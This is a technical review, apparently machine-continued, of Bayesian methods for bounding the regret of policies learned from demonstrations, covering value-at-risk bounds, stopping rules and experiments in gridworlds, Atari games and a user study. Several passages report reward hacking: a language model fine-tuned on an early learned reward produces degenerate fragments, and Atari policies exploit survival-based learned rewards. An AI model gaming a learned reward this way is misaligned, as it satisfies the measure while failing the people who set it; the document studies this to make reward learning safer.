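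The numbers are this large partly because Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the values, so it requires as many trajectories from a demonstrator who always does the same thing as from one whose behaviour varies widely. The factor $1/\varepsilon^2$ also means that halving the permitted error quadruples the number of trajectories required.

That factor is unavoidable if the guarantee has to cover every possible demonstrator. *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (Chakraborty and Ma, 2026) proves this for one-step tasks in which the learner knows a finite list of candidate rewards. The paper mainly studies systems that give several answers and get credit for the best, but it also covers a learner that gives only one. Suppose only one of two options is good, and the demonstrator picks it 52% of the time. The learner has to see about 1,700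 choices before the majority has a 95% chance of pointing to the right option. If the demonstrator picked it 51% of the time, the learner would need about four times as many. If the demonstrator always acts optimally, the number of demonstrations needed grows only in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$.

Their result shows how much an assumption about the demonstrator can reduce the data needed, although it does not involve a posterior. The Boltzmann model is a much more specific assumption than optimality, since it fixes how often the demonstrator will make each mistake.

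### The worst case over all weights

Brown and Niekum start from the demonstrations the learner already has and ask how large its regret could be. Let $\mu_E$ be the demonstrator's feature totals and $\mu(\pi)$ those of the learned policy. If the demonstrator is optimal, the regret is $w^\top(\mu_E - \mu(\pi))$. The weights are unknown, but suppose their absolute values add up to 1. The regret is then largest when all the weight is on the feature with the biggest gap, so

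$$\mathrm{EVD}(\pi, R) \le \max_j \left|\mu_{E,j} - \mu_j(\pi)\right|.$$

This is the worst-case feature-count bound. It is at least as tight as the one Abbeel and Ng used, because the largest entry of a vector never exceeds the vector's Euclidean length.

On the red-tile map, suppose the penalty for crossing the red tile is 4 and a perfect demonstrator makes one journey from each starting place. The demonstrator goes around the tile from A and crosses it from B, averaging 0.5 crossings and a length of 1.5 per journey. A policy that always goes around averages no crossings and a length of 4.5. The gaps are 0.5 and 3, so the bound is the larger gap, 3. The actual regret is 1, or 0.2 once the weights are scaled to add up to 1.

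The bound is 15 times too high because it allows weights of $-1$ on length and 0 on red. Under those weights, the tile carries no extra penalty, so a perfect demonstrator would have crossed it from A. The detour rules out these weights, but the bound still allows them because it uses only feature totals, not the alternatives the demonstrator rejected.

The bound also assumes an optimal demonstrator, and the learner must estimate the unknown $\mu_E$ by averaging over complete trajectories. This estimate may be inaccurate when there are few of them.

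### Value-at-risk

Brown and Niekum's main method bounds a policy's regret using the posterior over rewards. The policy has some regret under each reward function, so the posterior over rewards determines a distribution over regrets. The value-at-risk at level $\alpha$, written $\nu_\alpha$, is the smallest value such that the regret is at most $\nu_\alpha$ with posterior probability at least $\alpha$.

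After one detour from A, with $\beta = 1$, the policy that always goes round has these possible regrets:

| Cost of tile, r | Regret | Posterior probability | Probability of this regret or less |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 0 | 0.470 | 0.470 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.346 | 0.816 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.127 | 0.944 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 0.056 | 1.000 |

Its value-at-risk is 2.5 at the 90% level and 3.5 at the 95% level. The policy that goes round from A and crosses from B has a value-at-risk of only 1 at both levels. The method works for any policy, including one written by hand.

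With more than a few candidate rewards, the learner has to estimate the value-at-risk from samples:

1. Draw $N$ reward functions from the posterior, for example with PolicyWalk.
2. For each one, find the value of the best policy and subtract the value of the learned policy.
3. Sort the $N$ regrets from smallest to largest.
4. Report the $k$-th, where $k$ is a little larger than $\alpha N$.

With feature-based rewards, calculating the learned policy's value for each sample takes almost no computation, because the learner computes the feature expectations $\mu(\pi)$ once and takes their dot product with each sampled weight vector. Calculating the best policy's value requires planning for each sample, but PolicyWalk has already done this planning to calculate the likelihood.

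Regret here compares the learned policy with the best policy for each sampled reward, not with the demonstrator's behavior. The demonstrator can therefore make mistakes, and the demonstrations can be isolated state-action pairs.

### Why the 961st of 1,000

When 1,000 sampled regrets are sorted from lowest to highest, the 950th is an estimate of the 95% value-at-risk. Because the samples are random, this estimate is too low about half the time. Brown and Niekum therefore use a regret further up the list, far enough that they are 95% confident it is at least the true value-at-risk.

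Assume that regret has a continuous distribution. Each independent sample then falls below $\nu_\alpha$ with probability $\alpha$, like a coin that comes up heads 95% of the time. The $k$-th regret is at least $\nu_\alpha$ exactly when no more than $k-1$ samples fall below it, so

$$P(Z_{(k)} \ge \nu_\alpha) = \sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\binom{N}{i}\alpha^i(1-\alpha)^{N-i},$$

where $Z_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th smallest regret. The number of samples below $\nu_\alpha$ has a mean of 950 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1000 \times 0.95 \times 0.05} \approx 6.9$. Brown and Niekum use a normal approximation to this sum:

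$$k = \left\lceil N\alpha + 1.645\sqrt{N\alpha(1-\alpha)} - \tfrac{1}{2} \right\rceil = \lceil 960.8 \rceil = 961.$$

The exact sum gives the 961st regret a confidence of 94.0% and the 962nd a confidence of 95.7%. The correction of one half should be added because the sum stops at $k-1$. As written, the formula can come out one place too low. Trinh and colleagues derive the sum correctly but print the same formula in their algorithm. In practice, an error of one place in a list of 1,000 will rarely matter.

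The method needs a minimum number of samples. With probability $0.95^N$, all $N$ sampled regrets fall below $\nu_\alpha$, and then even the largest is too small to be an upper bound. Keeping this probability below 5% takes at least 59 samples. Bounding the 99th percentile with the same confidence takes at least 299. More samples also make the bound tighter. With 100 samples the learner has to report the 99th smallest regret, while with 10,000 it can report one at about the 95.4th percentile of the samples.

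The binomial argument assumes independent samples, but successive samples from a Markov chain are correlated. Brown and Niekum ran their chain for 10,000 steps in the gridworld tests, discarded the first 100 and kept every 20th sample, which reduces the correlation but may not remove it. In an extreme case, if a list of 1,000 samples contained only 50 independent values, each repeated 20 times, the 961st entry would be the 49th of the 50 values, and the confidence would fall from 94% to 72%. A learner should therefore use the effective number of samples in the formula, although this doesn't help if the chain has missed an entire region of plausible rewards.

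### What the 95% means

The level $\alpha$ is a share of the posterior probability, while the confidence level concerns only the error from using a limited number of samples. Unlimited sampling would remove that error but leave the posterior uncertainty unchanged.

To see what the bound guarantees, imagine that nature draws the true reward $R$ from the learner's prior and then draws demonstrations $D$ from the assumed model of the demonstrator. Given those demonstrations, the true reward has exactly the posterior distribution. The definition of value-at-risk therefore gives

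$$P\big(\mathrm{EVD}(\pi_D, R) \le \nu_\alpha(D) \,\big|\, D\big) \ge \alpha,$$

where $\pi_D$ is the policy learned from $D$. Since this holds for each set of demonstrations, it also holds on average over all of them.

The same reasoning gives a single probability that the sampled bound holds. The true reward behaves like one more draw from the posterior, so if the samples are independent, its regret is equally likely to hold any of the 1,001 positions when ranked with the 1,000 sampled regrets. It therefore has at least a 961/1,001 chance, or about 96%, of being at or below the 961st smallest sampled regret.

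None of this guarantees that the bound is correct 95% of the time for each possible demonstrator. On the red-tile map, suppose the learner sees one journey from A, plans for the MAP reward and reports the exact 90% value-at-risk. If the demonstrator took the detour, the learner always goes round the tile and reports a bound of 2.5, which is too low if the tile costs 1. If the demonstrator crossed the tile, the learner always crosses it and reports 0.5, which is too low if the tile costs 8. With $\beta = 1$, a demonstrator for whom the tile costs 1 takes the detour 12% of the time, so the 90% bound is correct only 88% of the time for that demonstrator. It is always correct if the cost is 2 or 4, and correct 99% of the time if the cost is 8. The average over the four costs is 97%, so the 90% guarantee holds on average.

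The shortfall can be much worse for demonstrators whose rewards have low prior probability. If a reward has a prior probability of 1%, a 95% bound can fail every time for demonstrators with that reward and still satisfy its guarantee. This matters to someone who owns one robot and needs the bound to hold for their own preferences.

Abbeel and Ng's guarantee holds for each permitted set of weights and requires neither a prior nor a value of $\beta$. But it only limits how much worse the learned policy can perform than the demonstrator.

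### Normalised regret

A regret of 2 means little to a person unless they know the scale of the rewards. Trinh and colleagues therefore divide regret by the regret of a policy that chooses actions uniformly at random:

$$\mathrm{nEVD}(\pi, R) = \frac{V^*_R - V^{\pi}_R}{V^*_R - V^{\mathrm{rand}}_R}.$$

A ratio of 0 means the policy is optimal, and a ratio of 1 means it is as bad as acting at random. Neither multiplying every reward by ten nor potential shaping changes the ratio.

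On the red-tile map, a random policy crosses half the time from each place. If the tile costs 1, its average return is $-2$ from A and $-3.5$ from B, or $-2.75$ overall. The best return is $-1$, so the random policy has a regret of 1.75. Always going round has a regret of 3.5 and therefore a normalised regret of 2. The other values follow in the same way:

| Learned policy | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 4 | r = 8 |
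| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross from A and from B | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Go round from A, cross from B | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.57 |
| Go round from A and from B | 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |

A policy can score above 1 by being consistently wrong. When the tile's penalty is 1 or 2, a policy that always goes around it makes the wrong choice every time, while a random policy does so only half the time.

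Normalising also hides some differences in raw regret. Always going round loses 3.5 if the tile's penalty is 1 and 2.5 if it is 2, but the normalised regret is 2 in both cases. And if all policies are nearly equally good under some reward, the denominator is close to zero, so a trivial loss can produce a large normalised regret. A designer who knows what a unit of reward is worth may prefer a limit on raw regret.

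### Tests in gridworlds

Brown and Niekum tested their bound on 200 random 9×9 gridworlds. Each square had one of eight features, and the agent moved in the intended direction 70% of the time and sideways otherwise. They drew the true reward weights at random and generated 100-step demonstrations from the optimal policy. In the comparison below, the policy under test came from one of Abbeel and Ng's algorithms, so that Syed and Schapire's theoretical bound would also apply. The figures are average upper bounds on raw regret.

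| Bound | 1 demonstration | 5 demonstrations | 9 demonstrations | Bound was correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value-at-risk, 95% level | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 98% |
| Value-at-risk, 99% level | 1.14 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 100% |
| Syed and Schapire | 142.59 | 63.77 | 47.53 | 100% |

The largest possible regret in these worlds is 10, because the rewards of any two squares differ by at most 1 and the discount factor is 0.9. Even after nine demonstrations, the theoretical bound is almost five times that maximum, so it is of no use here. Brown and Niekum calculate that it would take 23,146 demonstrations to bring the theoretical bound down to 0.94, the value their method reached after one.

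The success rates are less informative than the tightness of the bounds. The true weights came from the learner's uniform prior, and the demonstrator was almost perfect, as the learner assumed, so the guarantee should hold. A learned policy is also often optimal, in which case its regret is zero and any bound is correct.

Brown and Niekum departed from the model by removing repeated state-action pairs from the demonstrations, because they found that the likelihood was sensitive to pairs that occurred much more often than others. On the red-tile map, three detours from A would count as one. Removing repeats matters little if the demonstrator always acts optimally, but it discards information if the demonstrator sometimes makes mistakes.

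They also tested the bound on deliberately flawed policies, which they made by taking the optimal policy for the true reward and replacing its action with a worse one in up to 64 of the 81 states. After one demonstration, the bounds failed more often as the number of errors grew, except at the 99% level. After nine demonstrations, the bounds were correct more than 95% of the time, even for policies with errors in over three quarters of the states. Some extra failures are expected in this test because the guarantee applies to a policy that depends only on the demonstrations, whereas the experimenters used the true reward to choose the worse actions.

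Trinh and colleagues checked their bound on normalised regret in 5×5 gridworlds with four features, where each demonstration was a single optimal action in one state. The bounds were high after one or two demonstrations but close to zero after five or six. At the 90%, 95% and 99% levels, the bounds were correct in almost all the gridworlds. Since a 90% bound can fail in up to a tenth of cases, this suggests the bounds are somewhat cautious.

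### Ranking drivers

The bound can also be used to compare policies. Brown and Niekum tested this in a simulator of a three-lane highway with slower traffic. They gave the learner one demonstration of 100 consecutive state-action pairs, in which the driver changed lanes at random but never hit a car or left the road. The learner then judged three policies, and Brown and Niekum repeated this 20 times.

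| Policy | Collisions | Worst-case feature-count bound | Value-at-risk bound, 95% level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keeps to the right lane and avoids cars | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Stays on the road and ignores cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Stays on the road and aims for cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The feature-count bound ranks the safe driver last because that policy always keeps right, while the demonstrator used all three lanes. The bound counts this large difference in lane use as a possible loss. Even the worst driver spends little time in collisions, so they produce a smaller gap. The value-at-risk bound ranks the policies correctly because the demonstrator kept leaving lanes in which it was about to hit a car, which is good evidence that collisions are bad and that the choice of lane hardly matters.

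A learner can also use the bound to improve its policy. Brown and Niekum started from the policy that best fitted a single demonstration on a small grid of red and white cells. At each step they changed the action in one state, choosing the change that most lowered the 99% value-at-risk, and they stopped when no such change lowered it further. The improved policy avoided red cells, like the cautious policy on the earlier red-and-white grid.

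### Atari games

Planning for every sampled reward takes too long in a video game. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, avoid planning by using demonstrations that come with a ranking. They model the probability that demonstration $j$ ranks above demonstration $i$ as

$$P(i \prec j \mid w) = \frac{e^{\beta w^\top\Phi_j}}{e^{\beta w^\top\Phi_i} + e^{\beta w^\top\Phi_j}},$$

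where $\Phi_i$ is the total of each feature over demonstration $i$. The features are 64 numbers that a neural network computes from the screen. After training this network, the learner needs only the stored totals to evaluate a new set of weights. With 12 ranked demonstrations, which form 66 pairs, it drew 100,000 samples in about five minutes on a laptop.

Unlike the earlier bounds, this one is a lower bound on the policy's return, the level that the return exceeds under 95% of the sampled rewards. Bounding regret would still require finding the best policy for each sampled reward. The returns are in units of the learned reward, so one can check whether the bounds rank policies correctly but not whether their values are right. The rankings of the demonstrations came from the true game scores, so the method used more information than ordinary demonstrations contain.

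The next table compares some of these lower bounds with the actual scores. Policies A to D come from different stages in training an agent that had access to the true score, with A the earliest. The learner trained the MAP policy on the reward it inferred to be most probable.

| Game | Policy | Average score | Lower bound on return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beam Rider | A | 480.6 | 7.9 |
| Beam Rider | D | 2,586.7 | 31.5 |
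| Beam Rider | Do nothing | 0 | −1,557.1 |
| Breakout | D | 41.2 | 6.2 |
| Breakout | MAP policy | 401.0 | −370.2 |
| Breakout | Do nothing | 0 | 1.0 |
| Seaquest | A | 338.6 | 10.8 |
| Seaquest | D | 887.6 | 25.3 |
| Seaquest | Do nothing | 0 | 842.5 |

In most cases the bounds ranked A to D correctly. A policy that does nothing is harder to evaluate because it survives for a very long time in these three games, so a learned reward function that gives a little reward for each moment of survival will overrate it. In Beam Rider, doing nothing had the highest average return over the posterior, 102.5 against 57.6 for D, and its risk showed only in the tail of the posterior, which gave it by far the worst lower bound.

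In Seaquest, the bound failed by placing a policy that never earns points far above every policy that plays the game. Adding one ranked demonstration of doing nothing lowered that policy's bound to $-578.2$. In Breakout, the bound was far too low for the MAP policy, which scored 401 while the best demonstration scored only 32. The policy hit bricks that no demonstration had reached, and the rankings did not rule out that hitting them was bad. Adding two ranked demonstrations, one of the MAP policy and one of doing nothing, raised the MAP policy's bound to 289.1.

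The length of play also distorted other comparisons. A person demonstrated several ways of playing Space Invaders. Hiding behind a barrier without shooting got a higher bound than shooting at every other column of aliens, although hiding scored 0 and shooting scored 315. The player survived longer when hiding. When Brown and colleagues compared only the first 600 steps, the three highest-scoring demonstrations also had the three highest bounds.

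Fixing the length did not remove every error. Over 2,000 steps of Beam Rider, an agent trained on the true score earned 2,135 points and got a lower bound of 19.5, while the policy trained on the learned reward earned 649 points and got a lower bound of 38.1. This risk arises whenever a learner assesses its own policy, because training searches for behaviour that scores highly under the learned reward, including behaviour whose score is too high.

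## Rules for deciding when to stop, and how they performed

A bound on regret becomes a stopping rule once someone decides how much regret to accept. Trinh and colleagues ask the user for two numbers, a threshold $\varepsilon$ and a confidence level $\alpha$. Their learner declares the demonstrations $D$ sufficient when

$$P\big(\mathrm{nEVD}(\pi, R) \le \varepsilon \,\big|\, D\big) \ge \alpha,$$

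where $\pi$ is the learned policy and $R$ follows the posterior over rewards. With $\varepsilon = 0.3$ and $\alpha = 0.95$, the posterior must give at least a 95% chance that the policy loses no more than 30% of what a random policy would lose. This is the same as requiring the value-at-risk at level $\alpha$ to be at most $\varepsilon$. Bajgar and colleagues use the same condition with raw regret, and call a policy that meets it probably approximately correct (PAC).

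### The regret rule step by step

Trinh and colleagues give the learner one demonstration at a time. After each one, the learner goes through these steps:

1. Update the posterior and draw $N$ reward functions from it by MCMC.
2. Find the MAP reward and plan for it. The result is the learned policy.
3. Use the sampled rewards to compute the upper bound on the value-at-risk of the policy's normalised regret.
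4. Stop if the bound is at most $\varepsilon$. Otherwise ask for another demonstration.

The repeated MCMC runs take a lot of computing time, which Trinh and colleagues list as a limitation.

The rule tests only the MAP policy, so the learner can keep asking for demonstrations when a different policy would already pass. On the red-tile map, suppose the user accepts a raw regret of 1. The policy that goes round from A and crosses from B passes without any demonstrations. But after one detour from A, the MAP policy always goes round, which has a regret above 1 if the tile costs 1 or 2. With $\beta = 1$, the probability of those two costs falls below 5% only after three detours from A. A learner that looked for the policy with the lowest value-at-risk could stop without any demonstrations.

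Nothing in the criterion guarantees that the learner will ever meet it. Bajgar and colleagues prove that it will, on average after a finite number of demonstrations, if the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational and the learner chooses its questions by one of their methods. Their argument is that as long as no policy meets the condition, there is some state where one more observed action provides at least a fixed minimum of information about regret. The learner starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so it must run out. With $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, the expected number of demonstrated actions is at most

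$$\frac{4\,h\,|A|^2(|A|-1)^3|S|}{\delta\left(1-e^{-\beta(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}\right)^2}, \qquad h \le \log(3)\,|S||A|(|A|-1),$$

where $\delta = 1-\alpha$ and $h$ is the initial uncertainty. For an 8×8 grid with four actions, $\beta = 2$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.1$, this comes to about 2.4 trillion. In one of their own experiments, on a 10×10 grid with two starting states and a more reliable demonstrator, the learner met the condition with the same $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ within 50 actions. The theorem is useful as a proof that the process ends, but not for planning how long it will take.

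### Watching the policy instead of its regret

Trinh and colleagues compare their rule with two simpler ones adapted from supervised learning. The convergence rule stops when the MAP policy has stayed the same over $p$ consecutive demonstrations, where $p$ is called the patience. The held-out rule sets aside every $i$-th demonstration and learns from the rest. It stops when the MAP policy takes the demonstrated action in every held-out state.

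Both can go wrong on the red-tile map. Suppose that $\beta = 1$, every journey starts at A and the demonstrator always goes round. After the first detour, the most probable cost is 8 and the MAP policy goes round from both places. Later detours only make 8 more probable, so the policy never changes. With a patience of three, the convergence rule stops at the fourth detour. At that point there is still a 23% chance that the tile costs 4, in which case the learned policy has a normalised regret of 1.33 and is worse than acting at random.

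The held-out rule does little better here. If it sets aside every fifth journey, the first held-out journey is another detour from A. The MAP policy also takes the detour from A, so the rule stops at the fifth journey without having tested the policy at B.

The regret rule with $\varepsilon = 0.3$ and $\alpha = 0.95$ stops only when the probability that the tile costs 8 reaches 95%, which takes ten detours from A. A learner that has seen three therefore needs seven more before it can be confident about what to do at B. Two detours from B would be enough on their own, since they raise that probability to 98%.

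The learner needs more demonstrations from A when the demonstrator is more reliable. With $\beta = 5$, it needs 439 detours from A to tell a cost of 4 from a cost of 8, but only one detour from B.

The held-out rule is also a problem when demonstrators make mistakes, because once a mistaken action has been set aside, the learner can stop only if its policy makes the same mistake.

### Weighing information against its cost

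Another approach is to stop when the next answer is worth less than the trouble of getting it. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2021), in *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback*, give a rule of this kind for a robot that starts from a few demonstrations and then asks preference queries. In a preference query, the robot shows a person two or more trajectories and asks which is best. Each query $Q$ has a cost $c(Q)$, such as the time it takes to answer, and the robot stops when

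$$\max_Q \big[I(w; q \mid Q) - c(Q)\big] < 0.$$

Here $I(w; q \mid Q)$ is the expected information gain, which is how much the answer $q$ should reduce the entropy of the posterior over the weights $w$. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It is 2 bits when four values of $w$ are equally likely and zero when one value is certain.

The rule considers only the next query, but Bıyık and colleagues prove that considering later ones would not change the decision. The information in different answers overlaps, so a series of answers provides at most the sum of what each would provide if the robot asked for it now. If even the best query would cost more than its information is worth, so would any series of queries. The proof assumes that answers are independent of one another given the weights. The Boltzmann model makes the same assumption about demonstrations, so the argument should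 apply to them too.

In tests with 100 simulated users in each of four environments, including a driving simulator and a robot arm, the rule stopped close to the point where total information minus total cost was highest. The rule is designed to maximise that quantity, so the tests do not show whether the robot's behaviour was good enough by then.

The designer also has to choose the minimum number of bits that justifies another demonstration, but information about the reward may not improve the policy. On the red-tile map, for example, learning whether the penalty is 1 or 2 never changes what the agent should do. A more serious error is stopping too early. Suppose the threshold is 0.1 bits and all journeys start at A. The first journey is expected to provide 0.43 bits. After six detours, the next is expected to provide only 0.09, so the learner stops, although there is a 14% chance that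 its policy is wrong at B. If the learner could request a journey from B, it would still expect to gain 0.24 bits and would continue.

The next table shows where each rule stops when every journey is a detour from A.

| Rule | Stops at detour | Chance that always going round is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Convergence, patience of three | 4 | 23% |
| Held-out, every fifth journey | 5 | 18% |
| Information, price of 0.1 bits | 6 | 14% |
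| Regret, 95% level | 10 | 4.5% |

### Waiting for the posterior to settle

A learner could also stop when the entropy of the posterior levels off, an idea Trinh and colleagues leave to future work. Computing the entropy needs no planning beyond what the posterior already requires, but it measures uncertainty about the reward, not about regret. After four detours from A, the entropy on the red-tile map is 0.81 bits and the policy has a 23% chance of being wrong. If the demonstrator had instead crossed from A three times, the entropy would be higher, at 1.06 bits, because the learner could not tell a cost of 1 from a cost of 2. But there would be a 98% chance that the cost was 1 or 2, and in either case crossing from both places would have no regret. Any entropy threshold that let the learner stop after the three crossings would also let it stop after the four detours.

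Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, tracked a similar measure while inferring the reward behind a language model's training. They used reinforcement learning to make small models less toxic, with a toxicity classifier providing the true reward. They then paired each tuned model's completions of a set of prompts with the original model's. They treated the tuned model's completion as the preferred one in each pair and inferred weights on features of the text that would explain the preference, approximating the posterior with an independent Gaussian for each weight. They split the pairs into five equal rounds and used the posterior from each round as the prior for the next.

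They measured the posterior's width by the log-determinant of its covariance matrix, which here is the sum of the log variances, $\sum_j \log \sigma_j^2$. On Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, this sum fell in every round, and the inferred reward became better at distinguishing toxic from non-toxic text.

The more important result came from fine-tuning the original model on the learned reward. When Bou and colleagues used the posterior mean from the first round, the model learned to avoid toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". This is reward hacking, in which a system scores highly on a learned reward by doing something nobody wanted. With the posterior from the second round or any later one, the text stayed coherent and toxicity fell about as much as with the true reward. The reward therefore needed two rounds of data, which Bou and colleagues could tell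 only by fine-tuning. They do not set a value of the log-determinant at which to stop.

A stopping threshold for the log-determinant would be hard to choose. In one comparison, the log-determinant was −196 after one round of inference and −897 after five, while accuracy on pairs was almost the same, at 76.0% and 75.2%. The difference in log-determinant also looks larger than it is because the log-determinant adds up a term for every weight. That model's embeddings have 2,048 dimensions, so if each dimension has one weight, a typical weight's standard deviation was about 16% lower with five rounds.

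There is a deeper problem with using contraction as evidence. In this model, each pair adds to the precision of a weight (one divided by its variance) an amount proportional to

$$(\Delta\phi_j)^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[p(1-p)\big],$$

where $\Delta\phi_j$ is the difference in feature $j$ between the two completions and $p$ is the predicted probability of the preference. This is never negative, whichever completion the pair marks as preferred. A fully converged fit must therefore contract in every round, even on pairs with random labels. Bou and colleagues suggest that an expanding posterior would be a warning of conflicting data or a wrong model, but with this approximation an expansion could come only from an optimiser that had not finished.

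### Improving on a policy that already exists

Sometimes the robot already has a safe but mediocre policy, and the user only wants to know that the new one is better. For this case Trinh and colleagues define the improvement over a baseline policy $\pi_b$ as

$$\frac{V^{\pi}_R - V^{\pi_b}_R}{V^{\pi_b}_R}.$$

The learner computes this for every sampled reward and stops when a lower bound on it exceeds the user's threshold. The learner gets the lower bound from the worst 5% of the posterior, using the same method as for the upper bound on regret.

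The formula works as intended only if the baseline's return is positive. On the red-tile map, all returns are negative. If the tile's penalty is 4, always going round it returns −4.5 on average and the best policy returns −3.5, but the formula gives −22%, as if the better policy were worse. Dividing by the absolute value of the baseline's return would fix the sign, but a baseline return close to zero would still make a small gain look very large.

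An improvement threshold can also be impossible to meet. If the baseline is already optimal, no policy can improve on it, and the learner will keep asking for demonstrations. A limit on regret avoids this problem because an optimal policy always has zero regret.

### Tests in four simulated environments

Trinh and colleagues tested the rules in two discrete environments, gridworlds with four features and a driving task with traffic and off-road patches. They also used two continuous environments. In Lunar Lander, the agent lands a spacecraft, and in Lavaworld, a robot has to reach a goal smoothly without entering a randomly placed lava pit. A demonstration was one optimal action in a randomly chosen state in the discrete environments, and a complete optimal trajectory from a random starting state in the continuous ones.

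Trinh and colleagues ran the regret rule at the 95% level with thresholds of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. They tried patience values from 1 to 5 for the convergence rule and intervals from 3 to 7 for the held-out rule, and kept the two best settings of each for the comparison.

They scored the decisions with F1, which is

$$F_1 = \frac{TP}{TP + \tfrac{1}{2}(FP + FN)}.$$

A true positive ($TP$) means the learner stopped when its regret was within the threshold. A false positive ($FP$) means it stopped when its regret was above the threshold, and a false negative ($FN$) means it did not stop even though its regret was within the threshold. The score weights the two errors equally, though in most applications deploying a bad policy is worse than asking for a few unnecessary demonstrations.

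The regret rule had an F1 score near 1.00 at all five thresholds in the discrete environments, and it also scored highly in the continuous ones. The table gives the results of the statistical tests comparing the other two rules with the regret rule.

| Compared with the regret rule | Discrete environments | Continuous environments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| F1 score of the convergence rule | Lower | Lower |
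| F1 score of the held-out rule | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Demonstrations under the convergence rule | Fewer (median difference 12%) | More |
| Demonstrations under the held-out rule | More | More |

The evidence for the regret rule is mixed. It was not significantly more accurate than the held-out rule, but it needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations in the discrete environments. The convergence rule needed even fewer there, but it stopped with a bad policy more often. In the continuous environments, the regret rule needed clearly fewer demonstrations than either of the simpler rules. Trinh and colleagues think this is because the true reward is more ambiguous there, so the MAP reward keeps changing from one demonstration to the next. Both simpler rules stop only once the policy settles, even when every version of it would perform well.

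The statistical tests were Kruskal-Wallis followed by pairwise Dunn. The Kruskal-Wallis statistic for F1 was 71 in the discrete environments and 83 in the continuous ones, and for the number of demonstrations it was 358 and 601, all with p-values close to zero. These p-values are less exact than they look because the tests assume independent measurements, but all the rules ran on the same randomly generated environments, and the regret rule ran on each of them at five thresholds.

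The regret rule still needed many demonstrations in absolute terms. Trinh and colleagues report that it needed them for about 67% of all states in the discrete environments, and that it needed about six trajectories in the continuous ones. A demonstration from a random state often adds little, and letting the learner choose where to ask reduced the number somewhat. In a separate small experiment with a threshold of 0.5, they gave the learner either only informative demonstrations or only ambiguous ones, such as repeats or actions that many different rewards would explain. The learner asked for more when the demonstrations were ambiguous, as the rule intends, whereas a fixed number of demonstrations can't adjust for ambiguity.

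The rule based on improvement over a baseline needed a similar number of demonstrations. Its F1 scores were as follows.

| Required improvement | Discrete environments | Continuous environments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 40% | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 60% | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Trinh and colleagues attribute the lower scores at higher thresholds to false negatives. Because the lower bound is conservative, the learner sometimes underestimated how good its policy was and kept asking for demonstrations. This happened more often when the baseline was good and left little room for improvement.

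### Eleven people teach a robot

In the user study, 11 people recruited on a university campus taught a simulated agent through an online interface, one state-action pair at a time. Each person completed six rounds, one for each combination of three stopping rules and two environments, without knowing which rule was in use. In the gridworld, they taught the agent to follow a set of colour-coded rewards they had been given. In the driving task, they wrote down their own weights for the three lanes, collisions and dirt patches. Trinh and colleagues set the regret threshold to 0.3, the patience to three and the held-out interval to five. After each round, participants viewed the learned policy and rated from 1 to 5 how well it matched what they had intended.

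| Measure | Regret rule | Convergence rule | Held-out rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gridworld, states demonstrated | 22% | 45% | 64% |
| Gridworld, average rating | 4.31 | 3.47 | 4.00 |
| Driving, states demonstrated | 25% | 69% | 60% |
| Driving, average rating | 4.15 | 3.00 | 4.00 |

The regret rule needed significantly fewer states than either alternative in both environments. The differences in ratings were not significant, with p-values between 0.05 and 0.1. Every participant tried all three rules, so a test that compared each person's ratings across rules would have been more likely to detect a real difference, though with 11 people it might still have missed one.

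The ratings are also an indirect measure, because participants had to judge a policy by looking at it, which Trinh and colleagues consider difficult. A policy can look right and still lose a lot of reward in one important state. The experimenters had the participant's reward weights in both environments, so they could have tested the rule directly by computing the regret of each learned policy.

With people giving the demonstrations, the regret rule needed over 60% fewer than in the simulations with the same threshold. Trinh and colleagues suggest this is because people choose informative demonstrations, whereas the simulation picked states at random. That fits the earlier evidence on how people behave when they mean to teach. The convergence rule had needed the fewest demonstrations in the discrete simulations, but with people it used two to three times as many states as the regret rule.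 This may be because informative demonstrations keep changing the MAP policy, which resets the rule's count of demonstrations that left the policy unchanged.

Participants chose a suboptimal action in 14% of gridworld demonstrations and 8% of driving demonstrations, even though they had written the driving rewards themselves. The learner still stopped early and got good ratings, but without measured regrets we cannot tell how often it stopped too soon.

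### Does checking after every demonstration spoil the guarantee?

The regret rule tests its condition after every demonstration and stops the first time it holds. In a conventional significance test, repeated checking inflates the rate of false alarms, because each look at the data is another chance to mistake a fluke for a real effect. Whether it causes a similar problem for the regret rule depends on the source of error being considered.

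The first source is sampling, because each check estimates the value-at-risk from a limited number of sampled rewards and has about a 5% chance of giving too low an estimate. If the sampling errors are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one of twenty estimates is too low. Most low estimates do no harm, because the true value is so far above the threshold that the estimate is above it too. But when the true value is only a little above the threshold, each repeated check gives the learner another chance to stop too early.

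*Stopping Bayesian Optimization with Probabilistic Regret Bounds* (Wilson, 2024) solves this problem in Bayesian optimisation, a neighbouring field. Bayesian optimisation searches for the best setting of something expensive to test, such as a chemical recipe, using a probabilistic model of how good untried settings might be. Wilson's rule, which has the same form as that of Trinh and colleagues, stops the search when the model gives a probability of at least $1-\delta$ that the best setting found is within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum. He splits $\delta$ into one part for the model's own uncertainty and another for sampling error. He then divides the second part among all the checks, so the total chance that sampling error causes a mistake at any check is no larger than that part.

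The same correction would change Trinh and colleagues' stopping rule very little. To keep the total sampling error below 5% over twenty checks, each check needs a confidence of 99.75%. With 1,000 samples, the learner would compare the 969th smallest regret with the threshold instead of the 961st.

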